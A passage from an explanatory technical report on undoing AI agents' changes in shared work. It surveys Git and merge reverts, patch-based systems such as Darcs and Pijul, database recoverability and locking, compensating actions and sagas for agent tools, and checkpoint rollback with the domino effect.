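The first rate probably overstates the problem for agents' work in general, because a conflict is one reason a pull request stays unmerged. About 69% of the sample also came from OpenAI's Codex, which had a higher conflict rate (32%) than the other products. Neither study has a matching sample of human work. Ogenrwot and Businge cite research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but people had completed those merges, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

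The second and third rates differ widely, with 95% confidence intervals of 16.8–23.2% and 33.1–50.9%. Mixing products may not be the cause, since repositories that use several agents may differ in other ways. Mixed-product pairs were also rare, at 0.5% of all overlapping pairs. Most overlapping pairs came from one product working on several things at once, and about one in five of these conflicted.

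In Xu and colleagues' sample, about 42% of the conflicts were over whole files. One agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created a file with the same name and different contents. Reverts can cause the first kind of conflict too. If an agent's commit created a file and a colleague has since edited it, reverting the commit would delete the colleague's work, so Git reports a conflict.

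Neither study measured reverts, which could conflict at very different rates. Reverting the latest commit can't conflict if nobody has changed anything since, but reverting an old commit to a busy file very often will. Neither study built or ran the merged programs either, so their rates leave out failures like the invoice page and the lost spaces, and can't be used to estimate how often a clean revert leaves a broken program.

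### Reverting a merge

Agents often work on their own branches, which someone merges when the work is ready. If the merged work turns out to be faulty, the team may want to undo all of it at once, and Git can revert a merge like any other commit.

But the merge commit has two parents, the main branch and the agent's branch, and whoever runs the revert has to choose which one to return to by setting a single digit in the command. Choosing the main branch removes the agent's work, while choosing the agent's branch keeps that work and removes whatever everyone else had added to the main branch since the agent's branch split off.

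The bigger problem comes when a reverted branch is merged again. *How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) explains it in reply to a user whose team had reverted a merge, fixed the branch and merged it again. The second merge brought in the fixes but not the original work.

Suppose an agent's branch adds a file that calculates discounts and makes the invoices use it. The team merges the branch, finds wrong totals on the invoices and reverts the merge. The agent then fixes the rounding in a third file, and the team merges the branch again.

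| Main branch after | Discount file | Invoices use it | Rounding fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first merge | present | yes | missing |
| The revert | missing | no | missing |
| The second merge | missing | no | present |
| Reverting the revert, then merging | present | yes | present |

The revert removed the agent's changes from the files but not from the history, so Git still counts the first merge as having taken place. The base for the second merge is therefore the agent's branch as it stood at the first merge, with the discount file in it. Since then, the main branch has deleted the file and the agent's branch has left it alone. Only one side has changed the file, so Git keeps the deletion and reports no conflict. Git also silently drops any other work from the first merge that was already right and that the agent therefore left unchanged. If the agent had made its fix inside the discount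 file, Git would have reported a conflict, because one side edited the file and the other deleted it.

Git's manual warns that reverting a merge "declares that you will never want the tree changes" it brought in. A team that later wants those changes has to revert the revert before merging again.

Reverting the revert is the wrong remedy if the agent has rebuilt its work as new commits on top of the updated main branch. The new commits then merge normally, and reverting the revert would bring the old version back as well, with many overlapping edits. An agent told to "bring the discounts back" has to find out whether the work was rebuilt this way, and the log may not make that easy. Arch Linux's *git-revert* manual page mentions that repeatedly reverting reverts produces subject lines that begin "Reapply" and then "Reapply" again, and it strongly recommends explaining why the original commit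 was reverted. The explanation matters more when the next reader is an agent that knows the project's past only from its log.

Torvalds and Hamano prefer to avoid reverting merges because doing so creates one large commit that undoes the whole branch, which makes it hard to trace later faults to a particular change. They advise finding the commit that caused the problem and fixing or reverting only that one, though they accept that sometimes the whole branch has to be reverted.

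### Systems that store changes

Git stores versions of a project and works out the changes between them when it merges. Darcs and Pijul store the changes themselves, also called patches. They can remove an old patch if it can be reordered to come after the later ones.

Roundy (2009), in *Theory of patches*, sets out the principle behind Darcs. Suppose patch P₁ comes first and P₂ second, written P₂P₁. The two commute if adjusted versions of them can run in the opposite order with the same result:

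P₂P₁ ↔ P₁′P₂′

Suppose patch P₁ inserts two lines at the top of a file, and patch P₂ then corrects a word on line 9. In the opposite order, P₂′ corrects the word on line 7, and P₁′ then inserts the two lines. Because P₁′ is last, dropping it removes the insertion and keeps the correction. With more patches, the unwanted one has to swap places with each later patch in turn, much as in Prakash and Knister's selective undo.

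Some pairs of patches can't be reordered. If P₁ creates a file and P₂ edits it, P₂ can't run first. Roundy defines P₂ as depending on P₁ if the two don't commute, so a user who removes P₁ also has to remove P₂. According to a developer's answer in the mailing-list thread *Request for more details*, Darcs keeps no explicit list of dependencies and finds them by trying to commute patches, though users can add some by hand.

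Darcs also has a type of patch for renaming, which replaces every occurrence of a name. If an agent renames a function in forty places and a person later edits one of those lines, reverting the rename in Git would cause a conflict on that line. Roundy writes that Darcs can combine a rename patch with almost any ordinary edit and get the result users want. The exception is an edit that already uses the new name, which he considers a real conflict. Pijul doesn't yet support this type of patch.

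Pijul determines dependencies from the text. A change that adds a line depends on whichever changes introduced the lines just above and below it, and a change that deletes a line depends on the change that introduced that line. These rules see only positions in a file, so they err in the same directions as Git. Suppose an agent's commit adds the tax function, and someone later wants to remove it:

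| Later change | Git's revert | Removal in Pijul | Does it need the tax function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects a line far away in the same file | clean | allowed | no |
| A person adds an unrelated line directly below the function | conflict | refused | no |
| An agent calls the function from another file | clean | allowed | yes |

Pijul's manual says scripts may add dependencies between changes based on the meaning of the code. Without such a script, reverting the change that added a tax function would break an invoice page that uses it, just as it would in Git.

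Pijul won't remove a change that others depend on, so users can be forced to remove changes they want to keep. In the forum thread *Dependency Removal*, a user describes having to remove several wanted changes while trying to take a copy of WordPress from version 6.0 back to 5.9, with no good way to see what depended on what. Some dependencies surprise users. According to a reply in *Why these patches don't commute?*, one reason is that Pijul has to distinguish a person who deleted a paragraph after seeing a colleague's new line in it from a person who deleted it without knowing about the line.

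Removing a patch also leaves less of a trail than a Git revert. According to its help text, the Darcs command "obliterate" deletes patches completely from the user's own copy of the project. People can lose valuable code this way, so the command has an option to save the removed patches in a file. Colleagues who already have the patch keep it. For shared work, a recorded revert is easier for everyone to follow.

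### Making an agent's commits easier to revert

Keeping commits small is the best-supported way to reduce conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge grouped pull requests by the number of lines they added or deleted. About 9.9% conflicted in the group with a median of 2 changed lines, and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. The rate then levelled off at 32–33% and fell slightly for the largest pull requests. This is a correlation, and it concerns merges rather than reverts, but a smaller commit also leaves fewer lines for later edits to overlap with. Splitting a 25-line change into several commits helps only when one part was wrong and the team can revert that part alone.

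Commits can also be too small. If an agent renames a function in one commit and updates the code that calls it in another, reverting only one of them breaks the program. A good commit is a change that works by itself and that someone might want to undo by itself.

A revert undoes everything in a commit, which is a reason to keep each commit to one author. If an agent commits everything in a shared folder, the commit includes any unfinished edits a person has there, and reverting it removes those edits too. Git reports no conflict if nobody has changed those lines since the commit. Giving each agent a separate working copy also keeps other people's edits out of its commits. Neither study of pull requests counted how often agents' commits contain such edits.

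Of these habits, only running the tests after each revert can catch the broken invoice page. The evidence for it is mostly worked examples, like the failing test for the lost spaces, rather than measured detection rates. A build catches missing functions in languages that check for them, and tests catch only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The revert may also delete the tests that came with the unwanted commit, so protecting the invoice page depends on a test that the second agent wrote for it.

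## How do databases stop one rollback from forcing others?

Databases mostly prevent anyone from building on a change that might still be rolled back, whereas Git and Pijul deal with dependent changes after they have formed. *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) sets out the rules for preventing these dependencies.

### Transactions, commit and abort

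A transaction is one run of a program that reads and writes shared data, handled as a single unit. For example, a bank transfer is one transaction with two writes, one that takes money out of an account and one that adds it to another.

A transaction's changes are provisional until it commits or aborts. A commit makes all the changes permanent and guarantees that the database won't later cancel them. An abort removes them all, as though the transaction had never run. The program may abort the transaction because the account has too little money in it, or the database may abort it because the system crashed between the two writes.

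The guarantee matters because people act on it. A cash machine shouldn't hand over money before the withdrawal has committed, because the bank can correct a balance but can't take back the notes. (A Git commit carries no such guarantee, since anyone can revert it.)

Trouble starts when someone reads a provisional change. Suppose the price sheet is in a database. Agent A's transaction, T₁, changes the unit price from 100 to 120. Before T₁ ends, Agent B's transaction, T₂, reads 120, writes a quote of 240 and commits. Then T₁ aborts. With w for a write, r for a read, c for a commit and a for an abort, the sequence is:

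w₁[price] r₂[price] w₂[quote] c₂ a₁

The rollback returns the price to 100, but a quote that T₂ has already committed depends on 120. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the database then has no good option. If it keeps the quote, T₂ has used a value it should never have seen. If it removes the quote, it breaks the guarantee that committed changes are permanent.

Serializability, the usual test of correctness for simultaneous transactions, doesn't catch this. It requires the same effect as running the transactions one at a time, but it considers only committed transactions. T₂ is the only committed transaction here, so it has nothing to conflict with. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich give the same pattern as a case that a system checking only for serializability would accept. Hadzilacos (1988), in *A theory of reliability in database systems*, argued that serializability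 is inadequate when failures occur and proposed a theory that includes recoverability.

### Recoverable, cascade-avoiding and strict schedules

A schedule is the order in which the operations of several transactions run. T₂ reads from T₁ if the value it reads is one that T₁ wrote and that no later transaction has replaced, ignoring any that had already aborted. Schedules can then satisfy three increasingly demanding conditions:

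- A schedule is *recoverable* if every transaction that commits does so after all the transactions it read from have committed.
- A schedule *avoids cascading aborts* if transactions read only values that committed transactions wrote, apart from their own.
- A schedule is *strict* if no transaction reads or overwrites a value until the transaction that wrote it has committed or aborted.

Every strict schedule avoids cascading aborts, and every schedule that avoids them is recoverable. The reverse doesn't hold, as these short schedules show:

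| Schedule | Recoverable | Avoids cascading aborts | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁[x] r₂[x] c₂ c₁ | no | no | no |
| w₁[x] r₂[x] c₁ c₂ | yes | no | no |
| w₁[x] w₂[x] c₁ c₂ | yes | yes | no |
| w₁[x] c₁ r₂[x] w₂[x] c₂ | yes | yes | yes |

The first schedule fails the test because T₁ could still have aborted after T₂ had committed, even though both transactions commit and nothing goes wrong.

In the second schedule, T₂ waits for T₁ before committing. If T₁ aborted instead, the database could abort T₂ too without breaking any guarantee. This is a cascading abort, and it can spread through several transactions. In an example from UNSW's *Schedule Properties* lecture slides, T₃ writes X, T₂ reads X and writes Y, and T₁ reads Y and writes Z. When T₃ aborts, T₂ and T₁ must also abort, although T₁ and T₃ access none of the same data.

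Recoverability makes cascading rollbacks safe but doesn't prevent them. The database has to track which transactions read from which, and one failure can force any number of other transactions to roll back. Bernstein and colleagues report that database designers avoid cascades by delaying each read until the transaction that wrote the value has committed or aborted.

### Writing back the old value

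The third schedule has no cascade, because T₂ overwrites T₁'s value without reading it. Undoing the writes is difficult, though. The simplest method is to save each value just before changing it (the *before image*) and write it back if the transaction aborts. Suppose the price is 100, Agent A changes it to 120, and a buyer then changes it to 110 while Agent A's transaction is still open. Both transactions later abort.

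| Step | Before image saved | Price if the database writes before images back | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 100 |
| Agent A writes 120 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| The buyer writes 110 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Agent A's transaction aborts | | 100 | 110 |
| The buyer's transaction aborts | | 120 | 100 |

Agent A's abort erases the buyer's price. The buyer's abort then restores the agent's mistaken price, even though every transaction that touched the price has been cancelled by then.

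Under a strict schedule, the buyer's write waits until Agent A's transaction has ended. If that transaction aborts, the price returns to 100 before the buyer changes it, so the buyer's before image is 100. If it commits, the database never has to restore Agent A's before image. Either way, the saved value is the right one to restore.

This also explains why Planarian, the rollback system for agents, can erase a buyer's correction. It saves the old rows properly, but each command it sends to the database is a separate transaction that commits immediately. The buyer can then change the row while the agent's task is still running and could still be rolled back.

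### Locks held to the end

Most databases that use locking enforce strictness with a method called strict two-phase locking. A transaction needs a read lock on a value before reading it and a write lock before changing it. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same value, but a write lock prevents other transactions from holding any lock on it. Once a transaction has released any lock, it can't take another, which is enough to make the schedule serializable. In the strict version, a transaction also holds its locks until it commits or aborts.

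Suppose T₁ has written the price and still holds its write lock. T₂ needs its own lock to read or overwrite the price, and it can't get one until T₁ has ended. A schedule is strict when transactions always wait this way before reading or overwriting a value another transaction has written. Bernstein and colleagues' chapter *Two Phase Locking* notes that only write locks must be held until the commit or abort is complete, and that read locks can be released slightly earlier.

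Locks make others wait, sometimes for each other. If Agents A and B both read the same price, each holds a read lock on it. If both then try to change it, each must wait for the other to release its lock, so neither can proceed. The database breaks this deadlock by aborting one of their transactions, ideally the one whose loss matters least. That abort doesn't force others, because nobody else has read the aborted transaction's provisional changes.

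Too much waiting can bring a system close to a standstill. Tay, who wrote the part of the chapter on performance, gives a rough measure of the load:

k² × N / D

The load is k²N/D, where k is the number of locks each transaction takes, N is the number of transactions running at once, and D is the number of items that can be locked. Above a load of about 1.5, starting one more transaction blocks more than one on average, so less work gets done. If agents share a folder of 2,000 files and each locks 20 of them, five agents give a load of 1, and ten give a load of 2, which is over the limit.

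Tay's figure assumes that all locks are write locks and that transactions use every item equally often. Read locks reduce the load because they don't conflict with each other. If nine in ten locks are for reading, the load for ten agents falls from 2 to 0.38. But the load grows with the square of k, and agents read widely. If each agent locks 200 files, with the same share of read locks, the load is 38. The exact number means little so far beyond the limit, but it shows that an agent that searches a whole project would often block others in a system based on locks.

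### What agents expose

The same classes apply to agents if the whole task is treated as a transaction that commits when someone accepts the work. An agent that saves files directly to a shared folder, or sends commands to a live server cluster, exposes every intermediate step while the task can still fail or the user can still reject it.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that renames a function while another agent is writing code that calls it. The second agent's code breaks because it uses the old name. If the second agent instead uses the new name and the first agent's user then rejects the renaming, rolling it back breaks the second agent's code, much as reverting the tax function broke the invoice page.

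If the second agent is still working, someone can stop it or tell it to read the file again, which amounts to a cascading abort. If it has finished and its user has accepted the work, the history is unrecoverable in the database sense, because the accepted work depends on another agent's cancelled work.

Agents also break strictness by overwriting each other's provisional work, so reverting one Cursor chat can erase another's edits to the same file. The revert restores the chat's saved copy, or before image, which may predate the other chat's changes.

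Some recent proposals try to give agents a proper commit. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) suggests making an agent's changes visible only after the necessary operations and checks have succeeded. The paper's system, which analyses data, divides a task into cycles of exploring, acting and checking. When a cycle fails, the system discards the workspace changes and keeps the cycle's record out of the agent's memory, so that the agent doesn't go on using what it read there. The system scored 10.6% better than existing agents, including Claude Code, at completing data tasks, but this comparison didn't test whether its rollbacks affect other people.

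*Cordon* (2026) applies the cash machine's rule to whole tasks. It records the agent's local writes and deletions so that it can reverse them, and holds back external effects, such as emails, until the whole task has passed validation. If validation fails, it undoes the local changes and never releases the external effects. *MemTX* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents' stored memories, where saving an item does not yet make it reliable enough to justify an irreversible action.

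### Minutes of inference

An agent's tool call may take milliseconds, but Yang and colleagues note that the model's inference, which produces the agent's next step, takes seconds to minutes. An agent that reads the price, works for ten minutes and then writes a quote would have to lock the price the whole time, 60,000 times as long as a ten-millisecond database transaction would. Anyone who wants to correct the price has to wait, and a person may not know why the sheet won't accept the change.

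Tay's formula doesn't include time, so with the same number of transactions and locks, slow agents should reach the limit no sooner than fast programs. But with agents, each wait lasts minutes instead of milliseconds, and slow tasks overlap with more other tasks.

Transactions can avoid deadlocks by taking all their locks before they start. That requires knowing everything they will read and write, but an agent usually finds out which files it needs by opening other files. To be safe, it would have to lock every file it might need, which could be the whole project.

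Tay advises breaking long transactions into shorter ones. Splitting each one in half doubles N but halves k, so the load falls by half. For an agent, this means committing after each step, so that colleagues wait less. But if the fifth step shows that the plan was wrong, the first four have already committed, and the agent would have to undo them after others may have used them.

### Systems with nowhere to hide a change

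Many databases keep several versions of each value so that readers don't have to wait. While T₁'s 120 is provisional, T₂ reads the last committed price, 100, so it doesn't depend on the provisional value.

That requires a place to keep the provisional version, and live systems often have none. According to Lyu and colleagues, a running server cluster is a single system that the software coordinating the agents can't copy and later merge. An agent repairing the cluster has to run each command for real, because it needs to see the effect before deciding what to try next. A code folder is easy to copy, but many outside services, such as a customer's inbox, can't be copied privately.

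Lyu and colleagues' system puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. It lets reversible changes take effect at once but holds back any change that has no inverse until every agent earlier in the order has committed. If Agent A came before Agent B, the email with the quote would have to wait for Agent A to commit. The system thus applies the rule for recoverable schedules only to actions where breaking it would do lasting harm.

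### How far the comparison holds

A database can enforce these rules because every read and write passes through it, whereas agents and people can easily bypass whatever software records their reads. Bernstein and colleagues note that even a database has no record of the connection when a user reads the output of an unfinished transaction and types something based on it into another. They suggest withholding a transaction's output until it commits, but concede that this fails when the transaction needs an answer from the user partway through. Agents often show users provisional results when they report progress or ask for approval.

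Databases can also abort transactions freely because the program can usually just run again. Evidence on the overhead for agents is mixed. Lyu and colleagues, using tasks designed to conflict, found that locking removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) began by assuming that discarding a model's output would be "cripplingly expensive", but found that the typical overhead was close to zero on its three workloads. That result may not hold for an agent that has worked for hours. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue that long transactions lead to cascading rollbacks or severe slowdowns, and they prefer compensating actions.

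The biggest difference is when people discover the mistake. The theory assumes that each transaction is correct by itself and that problems come from crashes or interference between transactions. An agent's mistake may look like a success, and the user may notice it days after accepting it. In the original price sheet, Agent A finished its edit before Agent B read the price. If each edit were a transaction, that schedule would be strict, and the customer would still receive a quote of 240.

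## How can a change be undone after others have acted on it?

Once a mistaken transaction has committed and others have built on it, the team can no longer abort it, and restoring the old state would damage the work that followed. The team can still use a compensating action, which offsets the mistake with a new change and leaves the original in the history.

### Subtracting instead of writing back

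Suppose an account holds 100. An agent deposits 50 by mistake, which brings the balance to 150, and a person then withdraws 20, leaving 130. If the agent had done nothing, the balance would be 80.

Suppose an agent mistakenly adds 50 to an account holding 100, and a person then withdraws 20, leaving 130. Writing back the saved value of 100 would erase the withdrawal, just as Planarian's row write-back can erase a buyer's correction. The person would have the 20, but the balance would still include it. Subtracting 50 from the current balance gives the correct 80, even if whoever does it doesn't know about the withdrawal. A guard that checks for later changes would find 130 instead of the agent's 150 and block the undo, so the mistake would stay.

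Some databases use the same idea internally to reduce waiting. *MLR* (Lomet, 1991) describes a recovery method for databases that split a transaction into smaller steps. When a step commits, the database can replace the step's low-level locks with less restrictive ones, because it can undo the step with a high-level compensating action instead of restoring the earlier low-level state.

Subtraction works only if the log records the operation ("deposited 50") and not just the result ("balance is 150"). An agent that reads the balance, adds 50 in its context and writes 150 leaves only a record of the result. The operation also has to add to a value rather than set a new one. When Agent A raised the lamp's price from 100 to 120 and the buyer then entered the supplier's price of 110, subtracting 20 would have given 90, a price nobody chose.

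### Operations that commute

Subtracting 50 works in the bank example because it commutes with a withdrawal of 20, meaning that in either order the two operations leave the same balance and return the same results to whoever ran them. Darcs also reorders changes, but it adjusts each patch when it does, whereas these two operations run unchanged.

Call the starting state x₀, the mistake a, its compensation ā, and the later work b₁ to bₙ. The actual history is

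ā(bₙ(… b₁(a(x₀)) …)).

If ā commutes with each of the later operations, it can swap places with them one at a time until it comes straight after a, where the two cancel out:

bₙ(… b₁(ā(a(x₀))) …) = bₙ(… b₁(x₀) …).

The right-hand side is the state that would exist if the mistake had never happened. If any later operation doesn't commute with the compensation, the swapping stops there and the result may be wrong. The table shows what happens when different events follow the same mistaken deposit:

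| Event after the deposit | Balance after the event | After subtracting 50 | If the deposit had never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person withdraws 20 | 130 | 80 | 80 |
| The bank adds 10% interest | 165 | 115 | 110 |
| An auditor sets the balance to a verified 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| A person withdraws 120 | 30 | −20 | 100, because the bank would have refused the withdrawal |

In the interest case, subtracting 50 leaves an extra 5, the interest on money that should never have been in the account. A bank that knows about the interest can subtract 55 instead. After the auditor's correction, the right compensation is to do nothing.

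In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz asked the general question of when compensation leaves other people's work as if the original transaction had never run. Their model allows several kinds of correct compensation, from traditional undo to special-purpose transactions for a particular application, such as one that also takes back the interest. In their 2013 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace still found many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

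Reading a value doesn't commute with changing it, because what the reader sees depends on which happens first. Suppose an agent mistakenly adds 50 to a balance of 100, and someone then withdraws 20 and sees 130 left instead of 80. Compensating by subtracting 50 makes the balance exactly right, but it doesn't change any decisions that people or agents have already made based on the 130.

### Sagas

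Splitting a long task into shorter transactions means less waiting for locks, but a failure partway through leaves the earlier steps committed. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes writing a long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions make up for the ones that ran.

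Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations C₁ to Cₙ. If the first three steps commit and the fourth fails, the full sequence is

T₁ T₂ T₃ C₃ C₂ C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel for the night of arrival, and then can't find a car, it cancels the hotel before the flight.

The drawback of a saga is that other people can see its steps before it finishes. Suppose the agent takes the hotel's last room at 10:00, the hotel turns away another guest at 10:05, and the agent cancels at 10:10. The hotel's records again show one free room, but the other guest has gone elsewhere and the hotel may have lost a sale. Two requests for the last room don't commute, because whoever comes first gets it.

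### Pairing tools with compensations

An agent decides on its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write out the saga in advance. Perera and colleagues handle this by adding a layer between the agent and its tools. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) logs every tool call and its result. When a call fails, RAC takes up to three steps:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
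3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and runs a compensation for each completed call.

Each tool needs another tool that reverses it, such as a cancellation tool for a booking tool. The reversing tool also needs the right input, usually a value that the original tool returned, such as a booking's confirmation number. A developer can specify these pairs in the agent's configuration or in the tool's own description, and RAC uses a language model to infer any that are missing. After a rollback, RAC adds a description of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context so that, for example, the agent doesn't charge a customer a change fee for a hotel change that failed.

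Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a standard agent, the same agent with extra instructions on recovering from failures, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations before starting. All four mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate but completed only 2% of the tasks, because handing a request to a person can also count as a success. RAC had a 99% success rate and completed 99% of the tasks.

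They also wrote three scenarios with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each one three times:

| Scenario | Standard agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

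The flight scenario is the clearest test of compensation, since success depends on undoing bookings that went through. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems, including RAC, failed all three runs. They attribute such drops to hallucination and say that firm conclusions need more results. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so its scores depend partly on their repairs.

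RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Without this assumption, a rollback would stop at harmless actions that have no compensation, such as printing a line of text. But if nobody had paired Agent B's email tool with a compensating tool and the model found none, a rollback would also skip the emailed quote, as if sending it had no effect.

The action paired with a step to undo it can also be wrong for a shared workspace. If "set balance" is undone by setting the old value, the rollback writes back 100 and erases the person's withdrawal. Perera and colleagues report no test in which someone else changes the data between a step and its compensation.

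### Rejecting a compensation that others rely on

RAC reverses its own agent's steps without checking whether anyone else now depends on them. Chang and Geng, who also created SagaLLM, add that check in *Mnemosyne* (2026). In Mnemosyne, a model can only propose a change. Deterministic code then tests the proposal against a set of rules and the current state, and either commits it to a permanent log or rejects it with a reason.

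Compensations go through the same gate. Each record in the log lists the earlier records it depends on, and a record counts as effective until someone cancels or replaces it. The gate rejects any compensation that would leave an effective record depending on a cancelled one. For example, it rejects a refund that would cancel a stock reservation while shipped items from the same order still depend on that reservation.

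In the price sheet example, the quote's record would list Agent A's price change as a dependency, so the gate would reject an attempt to cancel the price change alone. The team could cancel the quote first and then the price change. By default, Oracle also refuses to undo a change that other changes depend on, but it doesn't count the quote as a dependent. Mnemosyne can count it, but only if Agent B's proposal declares that it used the price. Chang and Geng state that the guarantees cover only the rules and dependencies someone has supplied.

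Chang and Geng tested the gate on seven scenarios involving dependencies. Baseline systems without the gate accepted five invalid compensations. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and committed the two valid ones. They then ran four cases on Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes, with conventional checks such as format validation and duplicate protection. Temporal committed all four, including a compensation that left a dependent record without support. With Mnemosyne's gate added, it committed only the one valid case.

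They designed both the failures and the deliberately permissive baselines, and present the results as evidence that the gate works on the hazards it targets, not as a comparison with competing systems. The check slows the system only slightly, at least on a single machine, where it reduced throughput by 5.2–6.6%.

In one trial, four setups based on live Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models each responded to ten disruptions in a factory schedule that was already running. The gate accepted 24 of the 40 responses and rejected 16, one of them because it changed two steps when the limit was one. None of the accepted changes broke the rules. The gate might therefore be useful, since a language model that writes its own compensations would often propose changes the system shouldn't accept, although this was a small trial on one kind of task.

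### Compensating while others are still working

Dependencies may also form while a compensation is under way. Suppose Agent A reserves the last five lamps by mistake, and Agent B sees that none are left and orders twenty more. Agent A's compensation releases the five lamps and corrects the stock count, but it doesn't cancel Agent B's order, which the shop may not need.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists this as an open problem and notes that when agents' actions interleave, compensating for one agent's actions has to be coordinated with the others'. It proposes optimistic concurrency control, which lets agents work without locks and checks for conflicts afterwards, but it doesn't specify the check. Database software can easily tell that two writes to one row conflict, but it is much harder to write a general rule for whether releasing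 five lamps conflicts with an order to a supplier.

A smaller compensation affects fewer other people. Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules and repaired each one in two ways. On average, rescheduling all the unfinished work changed 59.8 operations across all eight jobs, while a local repair changed 7.2 operations across 1.8 jobs. However, the full reschedule produced shorter schedules.

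There is little evidence on how well any of this works for several agents at once. Ding and colleagues point out that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure it as a capability, and that they have not agreed on what counts as a "recovered" agent.

### When the compensation goes wrong

A compensation can fail like any other action. If the hotel's booking service is down, the agent can't cancel the room. In RAC's published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback and sends an error to the user. The rollback works backwards, so the flight, which was booked before the hotel, stays booked too.

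Retrying a compensation can apply it twice. Suppose the bank subtracts 50 but the connection drops before it replies. If the agent sends the request again, the balance falls from 80 to 30. Subtracting is therefore riskier to repeat than writing back a saved value, although it is safer when other people have changed the balance. The usual solution is to give each compensation a unique identifier so that the receiving system can recognize a duplicate. Mnemosyne does this in its own log, but an outside service has to recognize the identifier too. Chang and Geng's experiments didn't cover failed calls to outside services or confirmations that arrive late.

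A compensation can also come too late. In the last row of the earlier table, the person withdrew 120 before anyone noticed the mistaken deposit. Subtracting 50 would push the account to −20. If the bank doesn't allow negative balances, it can't subtract the full amount, and someone has to collect the shortfall as a debt. Chang and Geng's design allows for this by checking at the moment of recovery whether an exact inverse exists, whether a compensation can still satisfy the rules within its time limit, or whether a person has to decide.

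Other people can act on the compensation as well. Say the team emails the customer to withdraw the quote of 240 and offer 200, and the customer orders ten pairs of lamps at that price. The next day the supplier confirms that the lamp now costs 120, so Agent A's change was correct. The shop can easily put the price back to 120, but it has already accepted an order for 2,000 that should have come to 2,400. It can honour the order and lose the 400 difference, or email the customer a third time to correct the price.

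## How far back must everyone go when agents exchange messages?

Compensating actions correct the data but don't change the agents' own state. Sometimes an agent has gone so wrong that it is easier to restore its context and files from a checkpoint and restart it from there. This is safe for an agent that works alone. If it has exchanged messages with another agent since the checkpoint, the other agent may have to roll back too, which can force the first to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

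Researchers studied this problem in groups of cooperating programs decades before today's agents existed. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) explain why rolling back one program can force others to roll back. If the sender of a message returns to a point before it sent the message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver has a message that, according to the sender's state, was never sent.

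### The domino effect

Suppose Agents A and B start work at hour 0. Each independently saves a checkpoint of its own state every four hours, and messages arrive instantly.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both agents start |
| 1 | B sends A a message |
| 2 | A saves a checkpoint |
| 3 | A sends B a message |
| 4 | B saves a checkpoint |
| 5 | B sends A a message |
| 6 | A saves a checkpoint |
| 7 | A sends B a message |
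| 8 | B saves a checkpoint |
| 9 | A fails |

A returns to its latest checkpoint, and the rest follows:

1. At hour 6, A had not yet sent the hour 7 message. B's hour 8 checkpoint includes that message, so B returns to hour 4.
2. At hour 4, B had not yet sent the hour 5 message. A's hour 6 checkpoint includes it, so A returns to hour 2.
3. At hour 2, A had not yet sent the hour 3 message. B's hour 4 checkpoint includes it, so B returns to hour 0.
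4. At hour 0, B had not yet sent the hour 1 message. A's hour 2 checkpoint includes it, so A returns to hour 0 as well.

Both agents lose all nine hours, although they saved four checkpoints between them. This is called the domino effect. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025), Randell traces the term to his 1975 paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*.

The failure accounts for very little of the lost work. A lost the three hours since its last checkpoint, and only B's work after hour 7 could have relied on what A did in that time. The rest was lost because the checkpoints were badly timed, with each one including a message that the other agent sent after that agent's own last checkpoint.

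### How to test a set of checkpoints

A consistent global state is a set of saved states, one per participant, in which every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The state is still consistent if a message has been sent but not yet received, because that message is in transit. A system that guarantees delivery has to save such messages along with the checkpoints.

If messages arrive in the order the agents sent them, counting is enough to test a set. Each agent stores two numbers with every checkpoint:

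| Checkpoint | Messages sent so far | Messages received so far |
|---|---|---|
| A at hour 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A at hour 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A at hour 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B at hour 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at hour 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B at hour 8 | 2 | 2 |

A pair of states, one from each agent, passes if neither agent has received more messages than the other has sent. The pair with A at hour 6 and B at hour 8 fails because B has received two messages and A has sent only one. Of the nine possible pairs, only the pair of starting states passes. With more agents, the software runs the same test on every pair.

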